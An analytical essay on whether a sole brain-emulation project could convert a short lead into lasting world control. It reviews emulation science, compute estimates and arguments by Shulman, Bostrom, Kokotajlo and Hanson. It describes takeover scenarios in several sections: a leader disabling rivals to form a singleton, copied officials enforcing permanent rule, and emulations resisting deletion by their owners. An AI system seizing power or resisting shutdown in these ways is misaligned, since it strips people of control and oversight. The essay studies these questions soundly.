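# A sole brain emulation project compared with historical monopolies over decisive technologies

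## Brain emulation, technological leads and decisive power

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a human mind on a computer. An emulation would be a running copy of a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. If one organisation, public or private, achieved this before anyone else, that sole emulation project would for a time be the only one able to produce workers the way software companies produce software. Writers on the subject disagree about how much power this would bring and how soon rivals would end it. Nobody has emulated a human brain, so the evidence has to be indirect, and much of it comes from states and firms that once held some other important technology alone.

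### How emulation would work

*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) describes three steps in brain emulation: scanning a brain, decoding its circuitry and generating a model that a computer can run.

Scanning a brain destroys it, because technicians chemically preserve the dead tissue and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick. They photograph every slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people then correct its mistakes, a job known as proofreading. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and where.

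A wiring map can't compute anything by itself, so in the second step researchers represent each neuron with equations that take in signals from its neighbours and calculate when it fires. These equations contain adjustable numbers, such as the strength of each synapse (the junction between two neurons) or the time a cell needs to recover after firing. Even a simple digital neuron has hundreds of these numbers, and a detailed one often has millions, according to *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by Schons, the physician who led a 2025 survey of the field. To find the right values, researchers record living neurons and adjust the model until its output matches the recordings. The last step is to run the model, which requires a large computer and a real or virtual body through which the model can sense and act.

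*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches the original's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by reproducing the same internal causes, down to a chosen level of detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or report that it has none. An owner who wants an emulated chemist to work on new problems needs the chemist's competence, and a record of what the chemist once wrote is a poor substitute. A partial brain emulation, which models some functions of a brain but not a whole person, might still do useful, narrower work.

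A faithful emulation would differ from a human worker in several ways because it would be software. Sandberg lists "copyable human capital" among the consequences of brain emulation. Training a surgeon takes many years, but the owner of an emulated surgeon could copy the trained mind and then pay only for hardware and electricity. The owner could also save an emulation's state, store it for years and restart it from the same moment any number of times. Copies could be deleted too, so a mind might exist only for one afternoon's task. Sandberg also includes new ethical problems among the consequences.

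In Sandberg's model, the computing power an emulation needs is proportional to its speed, up to a limit set by how well the work of a brain divides among processors. An owner with enough computers to run a hundred emulations at human speed could therefore run roughly ten at ten times that speed instead. The claims that a sole project could turn its technology into lasting power start from these properties.

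### The state of the science in 2025 and 2026

Scientists have complete wiring maps for only two of the animals that matter most to the field, the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. The first worm map, from 1986, was a composite of several individuals and took 15 years. In 2024 FlyWire, a consortium based at Princeton, published a map of the brain of one adult female fly, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Two maps followed in 2026 that join the brain to the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. A news release in Business News This Week, *Researchers Publish First Complete Connectome of Fruit Fly Brain and ‘Spinal Cord’*, describes the first, which a team led by laboratories at Harvard Medical School and Princeton published in *Nature* in June. The other, of a male, appeared in *Cell* in September. It covers 166,700 neurons and 124 million connections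 and took seven electron microscopes a year to image, according to Innovate UK's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. Both teams claim a first, though Zanichelli and colleagues already listed a male brain and nerve cord among the finished maps in 2025, so the September news probably marks formal publication more than new mapping.

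The table compares wiring maps with recordings of activity. The figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues and from a companion text by Schons in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Share of neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 300 | complete, for about ten individuals | about 50% |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | complete, for both sexes | about 1% |
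| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | whole-brain images, proofreading unfinished in 2025 | about 80% |
| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre of cortex, partly proofread | 1–2% |
| Human | about 86 billion | one cubic millimetre of cortex, 104 neurons fully proofread | close to 0% |

The mouse brain is the next large target, and estimates of the cost of mapping it have fallen steeply. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging would cost $200–300 million and human proofreading another $7–21 billion. Twenty electron microscopes would have to run continuously for about five years, and the whole project could take 17 years. Schons now thinks it would take about $100 million and five years, because of three advances. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue until ordinary light microscopes can resolve its wiring, protein "barcodes" give each neuron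 its own colour, and a Google tracing program called PATHFINDER cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80.

But later in the same essay, he puts the cost of a first mouse map in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Schons's guide suggests a reason for the gap, as it allows $150–250 million for equipment and then $30–90 million for each map. The $100 million figure probably fits a project that spreads its equipment costs over several brains. All these figures are forecasts. The current American programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. For a human brain, simple extrapolation at current prices gives about $100 billion for the first map.

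Money could in principle solve the mapping problem, but data on brain activity are scarcer because activity must be recorded as it happens, while dead tissue can be imaged slowly. Electrodes damage the tissue they pass through, light reaches only shallow layers, and animals move. Zanichelli and colleagues found no experiment, in any species, that had recorded more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons individually and simultaneously. Even for the worm, the best recordings cover about 150 neurons in 16-minute sessions. Current optical methods can record about a million mouse neurons some 20 times a second. Recording all 70 million at Schons's target rate of 200 times a second would produce about 700 times as much data. He expects single-cell recording of whole mammalian brains to stay out of reach in the near term, and he writes in his guide that for the mouse it may not come until late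 this century, if at all.

Even a good wiring map may not make up for the missing recordings of neural activity. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in worms' heads and measured how the signal spread between 23,433 pairs of cells. The signals often took routes that the anatomy did not predict, because neurons also communicate chemically outside their synapses. However, Holler and colleagues found that the size of a synapse in mouse cortex predicts its strength. This has encouraged the hope that software could learn to infer activity from structure if researchers had data on both for enough brains. Schons considers this the most promising path to emulating large brains, but says that it remains speculative and may fail.

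Existing models show the same shortage of measurements. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues at Berkeley built a working model from the female fly map. When they stimulated its sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the motor neuron that extends the proboscis, as it does in a real fly. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains how little of the model was measured. The map supplied which cells connect and how many contacts they share. Other software predicted the type of each synapse, and every neuron got the same firing threshold and timing, since nobody can measure these cell by cell. Tests on live flies confirmed some of the model's predictions and contradicted others.

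In March 2026 a startup, Eon Systems, announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly, and showed a virtual insect that walked, groomed and fed. The brain model was based on Shiu's published work. When The Decoder reported the claim in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company had not yet released the new part, which linked the model to a simulated body. Eon also said it would emulate a mouse within two years, which seems doubtful because there is no whole-brain map of a mouse and no set of recordings to go with one.

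Larger models exist but rest on more guesswork. One simulation of the mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku has nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, the full human number, on about 14,000 graphics processors. Simulating five minutes of brain activity took ten hours, and the researchers extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan about a million times too coarse to show single cells. Hardware for a crude simulation at human scale therefore exists, but scientists lack the data to make it resemble any actual person. In November 2026 The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* reported a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over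 five years, along with doubts about the plan's feasibility and use. Depending on how its builders train it, the model could be a simulation in the sense above.

Schons guesses that a first human brain emulation might cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive by the late 2040s, but says it could easily cost ten times more and arrive 20 to 50 years later. Tens of billions is less than the price he extrapolates for the map alone, so he must expect costs to fall further. He expects the first models to be generic, pieced together from many brains, without any one person's memories or personality. Such a model would not be a whole brain emulation as defined above, and it might lack the trained skills that make a particular worker worth copying.

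A sole emulation project is therefore hypothetical, and today's field does not much resemble the start of one. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and much of what they produce, including the fly maps, is free online. How quickly this could change depends on which requirement is met last. Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios of how the technology might develop. In those where computing power came last, emulated animals appeared well before emulated people, giving plenty of warning. The breakthrough could come suddenly if neuroscience came last, after years of apparent stagnation, and there would already be enough computers to run a great many emulations at once. The current shortage of data on brain activity suggests the sudden route. Sandberg warns that the model mostly combines his own guesses, so the contrast between the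 two routes is more reliable than the odds he gives for either.

### Leads, decisive advantage and three kinds of monopoly

A lead is the calendar time between the first and second holders acquiring a capability. It doesn't measure how much the first holder gets done in that time. An emulation project with a one-year lead and workers running at ten times human speed would get ten years of thinking from each worker, though experiments, factories and negotiations would still take their usual time.

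The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as one large enough to achieve complete world domination, and a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, whether democratic, tyrannical or otherwise. Either can exist without the other, since a state might decline to use its decisive advantage and a singleton might form by treaty. The dispute about a sole emulation project is whether copyable labour could turn its lead into a decisive strategic advantage before other emulation projects, or other kinds of AI, caught up.

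No one has ever held a monopoly over anything like copyable minds, but some past monopolies were similar in part. Monopolies over weapons, secrets and services give their holders different kinds of power.

- **A weapon** lets its holder destroy or threaten. Rivals usually know that it exists and have every reason to build their own.
- **A secret** is worth most while nobody else suspects it, as when one side can read another's codes. Acting on it may give it away, so the holder pays for each use with some risk of losing it.
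- **A service** makes customers depend on the holder, who can then raise the price, attach conditions or refuse to serve them. Heavy use of that power gives the customers a motive to find or build an alternative.

An emulation project might hold three kinds of advantage at once. It could put its emulations to work on weapons, hide its success, or rent out the emulations' labour.

From July 1945 to August 1949, only the United States had tested nuclear weapons. This atomic monopoly is the example of a monopoly over a weapon. Its beginning and end are unusually clear, and it includes both extremes of conduct, since the United States used the bomb in war in 1945 and in 1946 offered, through the Baruch Plan, to place atomic energy under international control. Cryptography is the example of a secret lead, because intelligence agencies have sometimes had methods that outsiders did not know were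 possible, much as a project that concealed a working emulation would. Space launch is the example of a service, since a government or company that wants a satellite in orbit but has no rocket must go to someone who does. The clients of a sole emulation project would be in roughly the same position. None of the three technologies could do its owner's research as copied scientists might, which limits how far any of them can serve as a precedent.

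Three questions apply to each case: how long the monopoly lasted, how its holder used it, and why the holder did or did not show restraint. Restraint means not using an advantage that one could have used, so a holder that lacked the means to act was not showing restraint, even if the outcome looked the same to its rivals.

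## The case that a sole emulation project could gain lasting control

A monopolist normally has to rely on other people, who may leave, sell what they know or refuse an order. Supporters of the idea that a sole emulation project could gain lasting control think it would avoid this problem by copying a few people whose loyalty it had tested. They also think copied scientists could improve the technology fast enough to make a lead of months permanent. The argument depends on both claims, because loyal copies would not give the project lasting control if progress were slow, and a project that grew fast but couldn't trust its staff might dominate only briefly.

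### Copies that stay loyal

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, begins from the fact that people work unevenly because they tire, get bored and sleep. An owner who regularly saved an emulation's state could find the state in which it worked best, start a fresh copy from it for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. For longer work, a copy would first learn the background, and the owner would then save its state and start new copies from it to do the job in pieces. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour or so.

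The owner could improve training in the same way. It could have thousands or millions of copies of one person each learn by a different method, then use the best performers as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. The owner could also alter the emulation software to imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most such alterations to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but the project would need only a few to work, because it could delete the failures and copy the successes.

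Every copy begins with the motives of the saved mind, so whatever the owner learns about one copy's loyalties initially holds for all the others. The owner could put copies through psychological tests and staged temptations and monitor the software while they decide. Unlike a human agent, a copy restored from an earlier state would not remember being tested, so the owner could repeat the test as often as necessary. Values may still drift as copies go through different experiences, so Shulman proposes deleting each copy after a limited time and starting a fresh one from the same tested state.

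This works only if the copies accept deletion. Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims, and he gives some evidence that suitable people exist. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys the body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Someone with the first view may regard being deleted and replaced by a copy from the night before as no worse than forgetting a night out. Shulman concedes that the survey asked about a person's later self, not about copies living side by side. But other people would accept death for a cause, and a soldier ready to die once for her country might be ready to die a hundred million times if other copies could take up her life. Because the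 project chooses whom to scan, it has to find only a few such people.

The project could then make billions of copies of its tested minds and use them to staff an army, a police force and a civil service. Shulman suggests that there might be one copy for each of a country's other residents, enough to watch everybody closely. Most governments have had to worry about mutiny and about what the next generation of officials will believe. This government's control might last because it could restore its officials from one saved state at short intervals, which would give it much less reason to worry about either.

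A superorganism might also be readier to fight. Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. A first strike by either would destroy the other completely, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's inhabitants. If those inhabitants care about their own survival, they have a very strong reason not to attack. A superorganism would lose only copies, which it could replace after building new hardware with the spoils of war, so the threat of retaliation might fail to deter it.

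The example applies better to a whole society of emulations than to a sole emulation project. The owners of a real project would probably be human, at least at first, and would share the 90 per cent risk. To rebuild, the attacker would need its saved states and some of its chip factories to survive the retaliation, and it could take little from an enemy that its first strike had completely destroyed. Shulman's argument also depends on competition to produce superorganisms. He expects emulations' wages to fall to the cost of running them, so that a slightly more productive group could outbid the rest for computers. A sole project would face no such pressure and would have to build a superorganism on purpose. It would have a motive, because copies with shared aims could keep the price of their work high by limiting their own numbers, without help from copyright law.

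### Why a lead of months might be enough

Bostrom makes the best-known case that a short lead could be decisive. He writes mainly about AI, but treats emulation as one route to the same outcome. In his scheme, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort put into improving it divided by its recalcitrance, his word for how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply nearly all the effort. At the crossover, the system begins to contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else combined, and each later gain adds to the effort behind the next.

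Suppose a project needs a year to get from human-level ability to strong superintelligence, far beyond any human's ability. It takes nine months to reach the crossover, when the system starts to drive most of its own improvement, and three more to finish. A rival follows six months behind. When the leader reaches superintelligence in month 12, the rival is halfway through and three months from its own crossover. The gap is still six months, but the leader now has a superintelligence, while the rival's system still depends mostly on human engineers. Bostrom thinks the leader could use this advantage to disable its rivals and form a singleton.

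For emulation, the argument depends on how easily a project could improve its first working copy. Bostrom sees reasons to expect quick early gains. Scanning and interpreting the first brain might take a huge industrial effort, but after that programmers could simplify the neuron models and speed up the code. The project could also scan more talented people, and its managers could learn to organise workers they can copy and reset. Gains would become harder once the project had made the obvious improvements. Bostrom also says that emulations or their human supporters might campaign for workers' rights and limits on copying, though Shulman's willing copies presumably would not.

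The value of a lead depends on how fast both sides grow. If two projects double their output every *d* months and one started *L* months earlier, the earlier one stays ahead by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*). Shulman cites economic models in which an emulation economy might double every few weeks or less. A 26-week lead would give the leader about 90 times its rival's output if output doubled every four weeks, but only about 1.4 times if it doubled every year.

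Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one project could pull ahead even without a sudden leap in progress. He is answering the objection that a project could take over only by innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. In his model, each project innovates at its own rate and either publishes or hoards each innovation. A project can use its own hoard and everything that anyone has published. Since all projects can use the published innovations, the one with the largest hoard has the most to work with, even if the others together produce far more.

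Suppose the leader makes 12 innovations a month, the runner-up makes 10, and both keep everything private. After two years the leader is 48 innovations ahead, no matter how much other people publish. The gap would widen faster if each innovation helped produce the next, an effect the simple model leaves out.

Kokotajlo uses military history to estimate how large a lead would be decisive. He claims that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier, because weapons went out of date so quickly. For example, he thinks the Germany of 1939 would very probably have beaten the entire world of 1910. If progress became 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be equivalent to 30 years at the earlier pace. He believes a well-funded project could stay that far ahead, provided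 that leaks and spying didn't speed up as much as research. On these assumptions, he puts the chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30 per cent or more.

The short end of Kokotajlo's range requires the fastest progress. In his scenario, the leader's advantage shrinks from a year to six months. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, six months equals 5 to 50 years at the old pace. He gives 15 to 150, which would be right only if progress had sped up further by then. To be 30 years ahead with a six-month lead, a project would need progress at least 60 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. His model also concerns AI projects with human staff. A sole emulation project might be better at hoarding, because copies of one tested person would be less likely to defect, but it would still depend on human suppliers and on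 the people who had done the scanning.

### How much labour six months would yield

Both arguments assume that a lead produces a great deal of extra work, and how much depends on the number of emulations the project can run. Suppose a sole project has all of Colossus 2, a data centre in Tennessee that *AI data centers*, by the research group Epoch AI, lists as the world's largest in November 2026. An Epoch AI timeline puts it at 1.1 million H100-equivalents from July. One H100-equivalent is the peak performance of a single Nvidia H100 chip (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*), which is about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second on figures from Zanichelli and colleagues. The data centre could therefore perform at most about 1.1 × 10^21 operations a second.

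Nobody knows how many operations a second a brain emulation needs, because nobody knows how much biological detail matters. Zanichelli and colleagues quote a range of 10^15 to 10^30 from Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap. Participants in the workshop behind the roadmap found three levels of detail most plausible. According to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* (2015), the requirements are 10^18 operations a second for a network of spiking neurons, 10^22 for the cells' electrical behaviour and 10^25 for their metabolism.

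*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 essay, estimates how many existing chips one emulation would need. Its model divides every neuron into five compartments, which requires 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second if the computer updates every synapse at every step. Updating a synapse only when a signal arrives cuts this to between 3 × 10^17 and 10^18, and memory becomes the limit. The synapses' current state takes up 3 to 5 petabytes and has to sit in the chips' fast memory, so the essay estimates that each emulation needs 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents, with 20,000 as its central figure.

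That may be optimistic, since 3 petabytes would already fill about 37,500 80-gigabyte chips. An AI model helped write the essay and produced most of its appendices, including the one that works out the savings.

The essay also cites researcher Joe Carlsmith's much lower estimate of 10^15 operations a second for a computer that matches the brain's abilities without necessarily copying how it works.

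The table applies these estimates to Colossus 2 over six months. A mind-year is one year of a mind running at human speed without a break, or about 4.4 working years of 2,000 hours each.

| Basis of the estimate | Needed for one emulation at human speed | Copies running at once | Labour in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the brain's abilities by any method | 10^15 operations a second | 1.1 million | 550,000 mind-years |
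| Spiking neurons (low) | 10^18 operations a second | 1,100 | 550 mind-years |
| Five-compartment neurons, limited by memory | 20,000 H100-equivalents | 55 | about 28 mind-years |
| Electrical behaviour of cells (middle) | 10^22 operations a second | about a ninth of one | about 20 days |
| Metabolism of cells (high) | 10^25 operations a second | about 1/9,000 of one | about half an hour |

Where computing power is the limit, running the emulations faster would not increase the total work they do, because higher speed means fewer copies, as in Sandberg's model. If the data centre performs *H* operations a second and one emulation at human speed needs *c*, the project can run *H*/(*cs*) copies at *s* times human speed. Over a period *T*, each copy does *sT* of work, so together they do *HT*/*c*, which does not depend on *s*. At the low estimate, the project could run 1,100 copies at human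 speed or 11 at a hundred times that speed, and either would yield 550 mind-years in the six months. The 11 fast minds would each live through 50 years in that time, which would help with problems that one person has to think through from start to finish, while the 1,100 slower minds could work on more problems at once.

Where memory is the limit, the processors are idle part of the time, and a project could use that time to run emulations faster. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that an emulation could run at up to about five times human speed on the same 20,000 chips, which would raise the yield from 28 mind-years to about 140. Much higher speeds look impossible on that hardware, because the computer has to update every neuron once for each 0.1 milliseconds of the emulation's time. At ten times human speed, it would have 10 microseconds for each update,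 which takes about 11.

At the middle and high estimates the argument fails, because the largest data centre of 2026 couldn't run even one emulation at human speed. Renting more computers would not help much, because at the middle estimate all the world's AI chips together would run only one or two emulations. That stock passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

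Under the memory-limited estimate, the project would have the equivalent of about 240 full-time employees, or 1,200 if the emulations ran at five times human speed. At the essay's price of $2 per chip-hour, running the data centre for six months would cost about $9.6 billion, far more than hiring 1,200 scientists.

The low estimate gives a larger workforce, equivalent to about 4,800 employees, but it assumes the chips reach their peak performance. Much of that performance comes from tensor cores, circuits built for the arithmetic of AI models, which *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* assumes brain simulations can't use. Without them, the data centre would run about 74 copies, close to the memory-limited figure. Even at full performance, one emulated official for each resident of a country of ten million people would require about 9,000 data centres like Colossus 2.

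Only Carlsmith's figure implies an overwhelming workforce for the project, equal to nearly five million employees. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 130,000 people at its peak, according to Bostrom. But a program that needed so little computing power would probably leave out much of the brain's own machinery. It might not be a whole brain emulation, and might not keep the loyalties of the person it was based on.

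These results depend on 2026 hardware, but Schons doesn't expect a human emulation before the late 2040s. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a single site could run a thousand emulations at the middle estimate in about eight years. Growth probably can't stay that fast for that long, because the largest sites already use so much power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the current power of Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Memory bandwidth also improves more slowly than processing. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, bandwidth grows by a factor of 1.6 every two years, while processing grows by a factor of 3. Still, the argument is much stronger if computers improve for decades before neuroscience makes emulation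 possible, as in Sandberg's sudden route.

The first copies could also work on reducing the number of chips each emulation needs. Going from 20,000 chips to one, roughly Carlsmith's figure, would take about 14 halvings. To complete them within a six-month lead, the project would have to halve the number every 13 days. Bostrom expects early savings to be easy, which makes the first few halvings plausible. Nobody knows whether all 14 are possible, and the project would have to begin with a workforce no bigger than that of a medium-sized research institute.

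A sole project might at least buy its computing power cheaply. Bostrom reasons that if many firms could run emulations, they would bid up the price of computers until running one more copy cost about as much as that copy earned. A sole project would have no rival emulation firms to bid against, and might gain some monopsony power, a dominant buyer's power to hold down a price. In 2026 the discount would probably be small, because AI companies want the same chips. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that the 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

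### The case for one trusted project

Some of these writers hope that whoever gains such power will use it to make the world safer. Kokotajlo doesn't expect a human group to take over the world. He thinks a project that had made its own AI safe might decline to take control and instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised projects. Bostrom imagines a leader so far ahead that it could persuade other nations to disarm. If it did so for everyone's benefit, and replaced arms races with a fair and representative world government, he is not sure anyone could raise a convincing moral objection.

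Emulation is particularly appealing for this purpose because an emulation would start with the values of the person it copied. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* describes two such proposals. In one, a project copies trusted people and runs them fast during a dangerous period in the development of AI. In the other, it gradually enhances an emulation until it becomes a superintelligence that still has human values. The essay rejects both, partly because AI would probably be better and cheaper by then. It considers emulations most useful if countries had first agreed to stop developing more advanced AI, and puts the chance that they agree and emulations are useful at about 1 per cent.

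Shulman offers a more detailed plan for enforcing agreements. Two governments that distrust each other, each staffed by copies from its own superorganism, sign a treaty against dangerous technology. Joint teams of copies from both sides then inspect both countries. Each team runs inside a program that protects its members from tampering and whose code anyone can read. All the members see the same evidence, and each can independently warn the outside world of a violation. Their messages must be short and public so that nobody can hide a code in them. The inspectors also return regularly to an earlier saved state, which erases what they have learned about the other side's defences. Each government could then let the teams in without fearing that they would prepare an attack. Shulman thinks that larger versions of the arrangement could join many superorganisms into a singleton.

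A sole emulation project could not set up such teams by itself, since the plan needs copies that the other side trusts. It could offer to emulate people the other government chose, but that government would have to let a foreign project scan its officials and then believe that the project had not altered the copies. Open code would help with the inspection program, but it would not show what had happened in the scanning laboratory. Sharing the technology would solve this problem but would end the monopoly.

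The hopeful version also assumes that the emulation works well enough to be trusted. Drugs and small genetic differences can change a person's judgement and mood, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* warns that an inaccurate emulation might behave like someone who is drunk or insane. Even a perfect copy might not stay trustworthy in a position that no human has ever held. The loyalty tests in Shulman's argument would show the project's owners whether a copy would obey them, but would not reassure outsiders who distrust the owners. Shulman himself warns that the same copied officials could enforce either a liberal constitution or an "appalling and permanent totalitarianism", which he considers a threat to humanity's whole future. He also fears that competition might give emulations inhuman values before they managed to cooperate, and wants projects to choose and test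 the first ones with this in mind. He calls his paper a very brief sketch.

Kokotajlo says he isn't very confident in his case either. He describes it as an argument by historical analogy, says he is no historian, and announced in the piece that he meant to replace it with a better version. Bostrom considers a fast or medium-speed transition more likely than a slow one, but does not rule out a slow one lasting years or decades. In that case he expects several projects to develop side by side, perhaps with none ever far enough ahead to dominate the rest.

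## The case that its lead would be short or contained

Sceptics think a sole emulation project would soon lose its lead or find little use for it. Rivals could copy or steal the technology, and governments could seize or wreck the project before it finished. Cheap AI might also leave little demand for emulated workers.

### Rival firms

The economist Robin Hanson, who has written about emulation since 1994, expects many firms to compete. In the scenario he later expanded into a book, *The Age of Em*, these firms scan many different people and sell the labour of the most productive. No firm can charge a monopoly price, because its customers can go to a rival.

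In his blog post *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson answers Shulman's argument about superorganisms. He agrees that workers with the same values cooperate more easily, but thinks that keeping their values the same gets harder as the group grows. For example, a brain is more unified than a species, and a firm is more unified than a nation. He concludes that emulations would at most form somewhat larger organisations than people do, far short of one organisation running the world.

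He also doubts that a project could keep returning its workers to one saved state without slowing its own research. Suppose it has copies of one engineer working on chips, microscopes and software. After a year each copy knows things the others don't, and they may be hard to merge into a single mind. If the project resets them all, it loses what they learned. If it makes every new copy from the one that is best on average, the new copies may be much worse at each job than a specialist. It could keep all the specialists, but then their values might drift apart, which the resets were supposed to prevent.

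Hanson also points out that genetic and cultural evolution has long shaped people to work in loyal teams, so selecting for even more loyalty would probably make them worse at something else, such as thinking flexibly. He expects ordinary contracts and property rights to bring most of the benefits that Shulman wants from shared values. Before an owner copied someone, that person could agree that the copy would start with certain resources and that its life would end when it could no longer pay its running costs. People willing to accept such a deal should be much easier to find than people devoted to a superorganism.

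A monopolist can tolerate inefficient workers while it has no rivals, so these objections matter only if rivals appear soon. In a comment on *Surprised by Brains*, a 2008 dialogue by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, Hanson explains why he expects them to. Useful genes rarely cross between species, so early humans couldn't pass their better brains on to chimpanzees, and the advantage spread only as humans did. Among humans, however, inventions also spread by imitation and communication, which has limited how far any inventor could get ahead. Anyone who thinks emulation would be different has to explain what would stop it from spreading the same way.

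In *Total Tech Wars*, an essay from the same month, Hanson warns that believing in a winner-takes-all race could bring one about. Firms that think their rivals want to dominate the world will hoard their discoveries and prepare to fight, while firms that expect their rivals to seek profits within the law can trade with them and come to depend on them. He adds that governments have wasted a lot of money on technological races because they overestimated the advantage of being first.

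But Hanson concedes that if one group makes the last modelling breakthrough when computers are already cheap, it could suddenly become enormously rich. If that group believed it was at war, it might then turn its wealth into an overwhelming military advantage. This is Sandberg's sudden route. Hanson's hope for a gradual transition, in which emulations replace human workers as computing costs fall, depends on scanning and neuron models being ready well before computers are cheap.

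Yudkowsky replied that how steeply a technology advances can matter more than what people believe about it. Where progress is smooth, nobody dominates even if everyone keeps secrets. Where it is steeper, the leader dominates only if the participants keep their discoveries secret, and this is the only case in which expecting a race can bring one about. Where it is steepest, one further discovery can let its owner take over even if everyone has shared all earlier discoveries. He put AI in the steepest class. Emulation on 2026 hardware would probably belong in one of the two less steep classes, because the first group to succeed could run only a few dozen copies in the world's largest data centre.

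Shulman argues against the idea of a peaceful market in *“Evicting” Brain Emulations* (2008). He imagines a data centre running millions of copies of a programmer called Alice, all expert in one programming language. A new language arrives, copies of Bob learn it and offer to do the work for less, and the data centre's owner prepares to delete the Alices. If the Alices resist, with millions of other threatened emulations as possible allies, the human owners could lose everything. If they accept deletion, owners must have extraordinary control over their emulations, and somebody could use the same control to build a singleton.

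This dilemma leaves out the possibility that a worker's copies might honour a deal she made before they existed but refuse to help their employer conquer a country. Hanson expects firms to choose whom to scan by sanity and earning power, and doubts that such people's copies would stay united in a strong cartel, since ideologues split into factions and even twins fight. But a sole project has no competitors to undercut it, so it could choose less productive people for their obedience. His expectations therefore fit a profit-seeking firm much better than a government that has decided to rule.

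### Theft and leaks

A rival could save years of research by stealing the results. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that much depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. They consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can keep thieves from using their processors, and more likely to destabilise relations between states if they can't. If emulation existed, a thief who took over a data centre could use its computing power to run a workforce.

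A thief could also steal an emulation itself. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that a description of one person's brain would take up about 2 petabytes, nearly all of it describing synapses. Copying that much over a connection of 10 gigabits a second would take almost three weeks, so an alert owner might notice. The thief would then need about 20,000 of today's leading AI chips to run the emulation, which would still have the loyalties the project had chosen it for. The thief might eventually get it to cooperate by resetting and testing it, since a thief could use Shulman's methods as easily as an owner could.

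The general equations for how neurons behave would be a better target for theft than a person's wiring. They would take up far less space and, according to the essay, would probably be much the same for everyone, so researchers would have to work them out only once. A rival that stole them could scan people of its own choice. Governments would probably try to steal them. *Part 1 Direct help with AI info and computer security* cites the security researchers Jeffrey Ladish and Lennart Heim, who think it very likely that advanced attackers will target organisations developing human-level AI. An emulation project close to success would be just as tempting a target.

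Eckersley and Sandberg recommend open research and free software because they tentatively believe that the computers that run emulations can be kept secure. They think publishing the technology would then make it safer, but may make it more dangerous if computers are hopelessly insecure.

Eckersley and Sandberg's advice to publish would shorten a monopoly, because anyone with enough equipment could follow the published methods. A sole project could refuse to publish, though, and it could keep its lead longest if computers were secure, which Eckersley and Sandberg consider the safest conditions. If computers were insecure, the lead should be short, but it would end through theft, and they consider those conditions more dangerous.

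It is hard to predict whether the field will stay as open as it is today. Eth and colleagues named two main uncertainties about the technology's future in a 2013 paper, which the careers charity 80,000 Hours summarised in *Whole brain emulation*. They were unsure whether scientists could build tiny probes to record from living brains, and whether the culture around emulation would become cooperative or competitive.

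Eckersley and Sandberg also think earlier emulation would be safer, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. The estimates for Colossus 2 support this, since a project that succeeded with 2026 hardware would have a small and very expensive staff of emulations. With less confidence, they suggest that scanning brains before scientists fully understand them may be safer, because there would be more emulations at the start. If many people had already been scanned when the first neuron models worked, the early emulations might have varied backgrounds and loyalties, and perhaps different owners.

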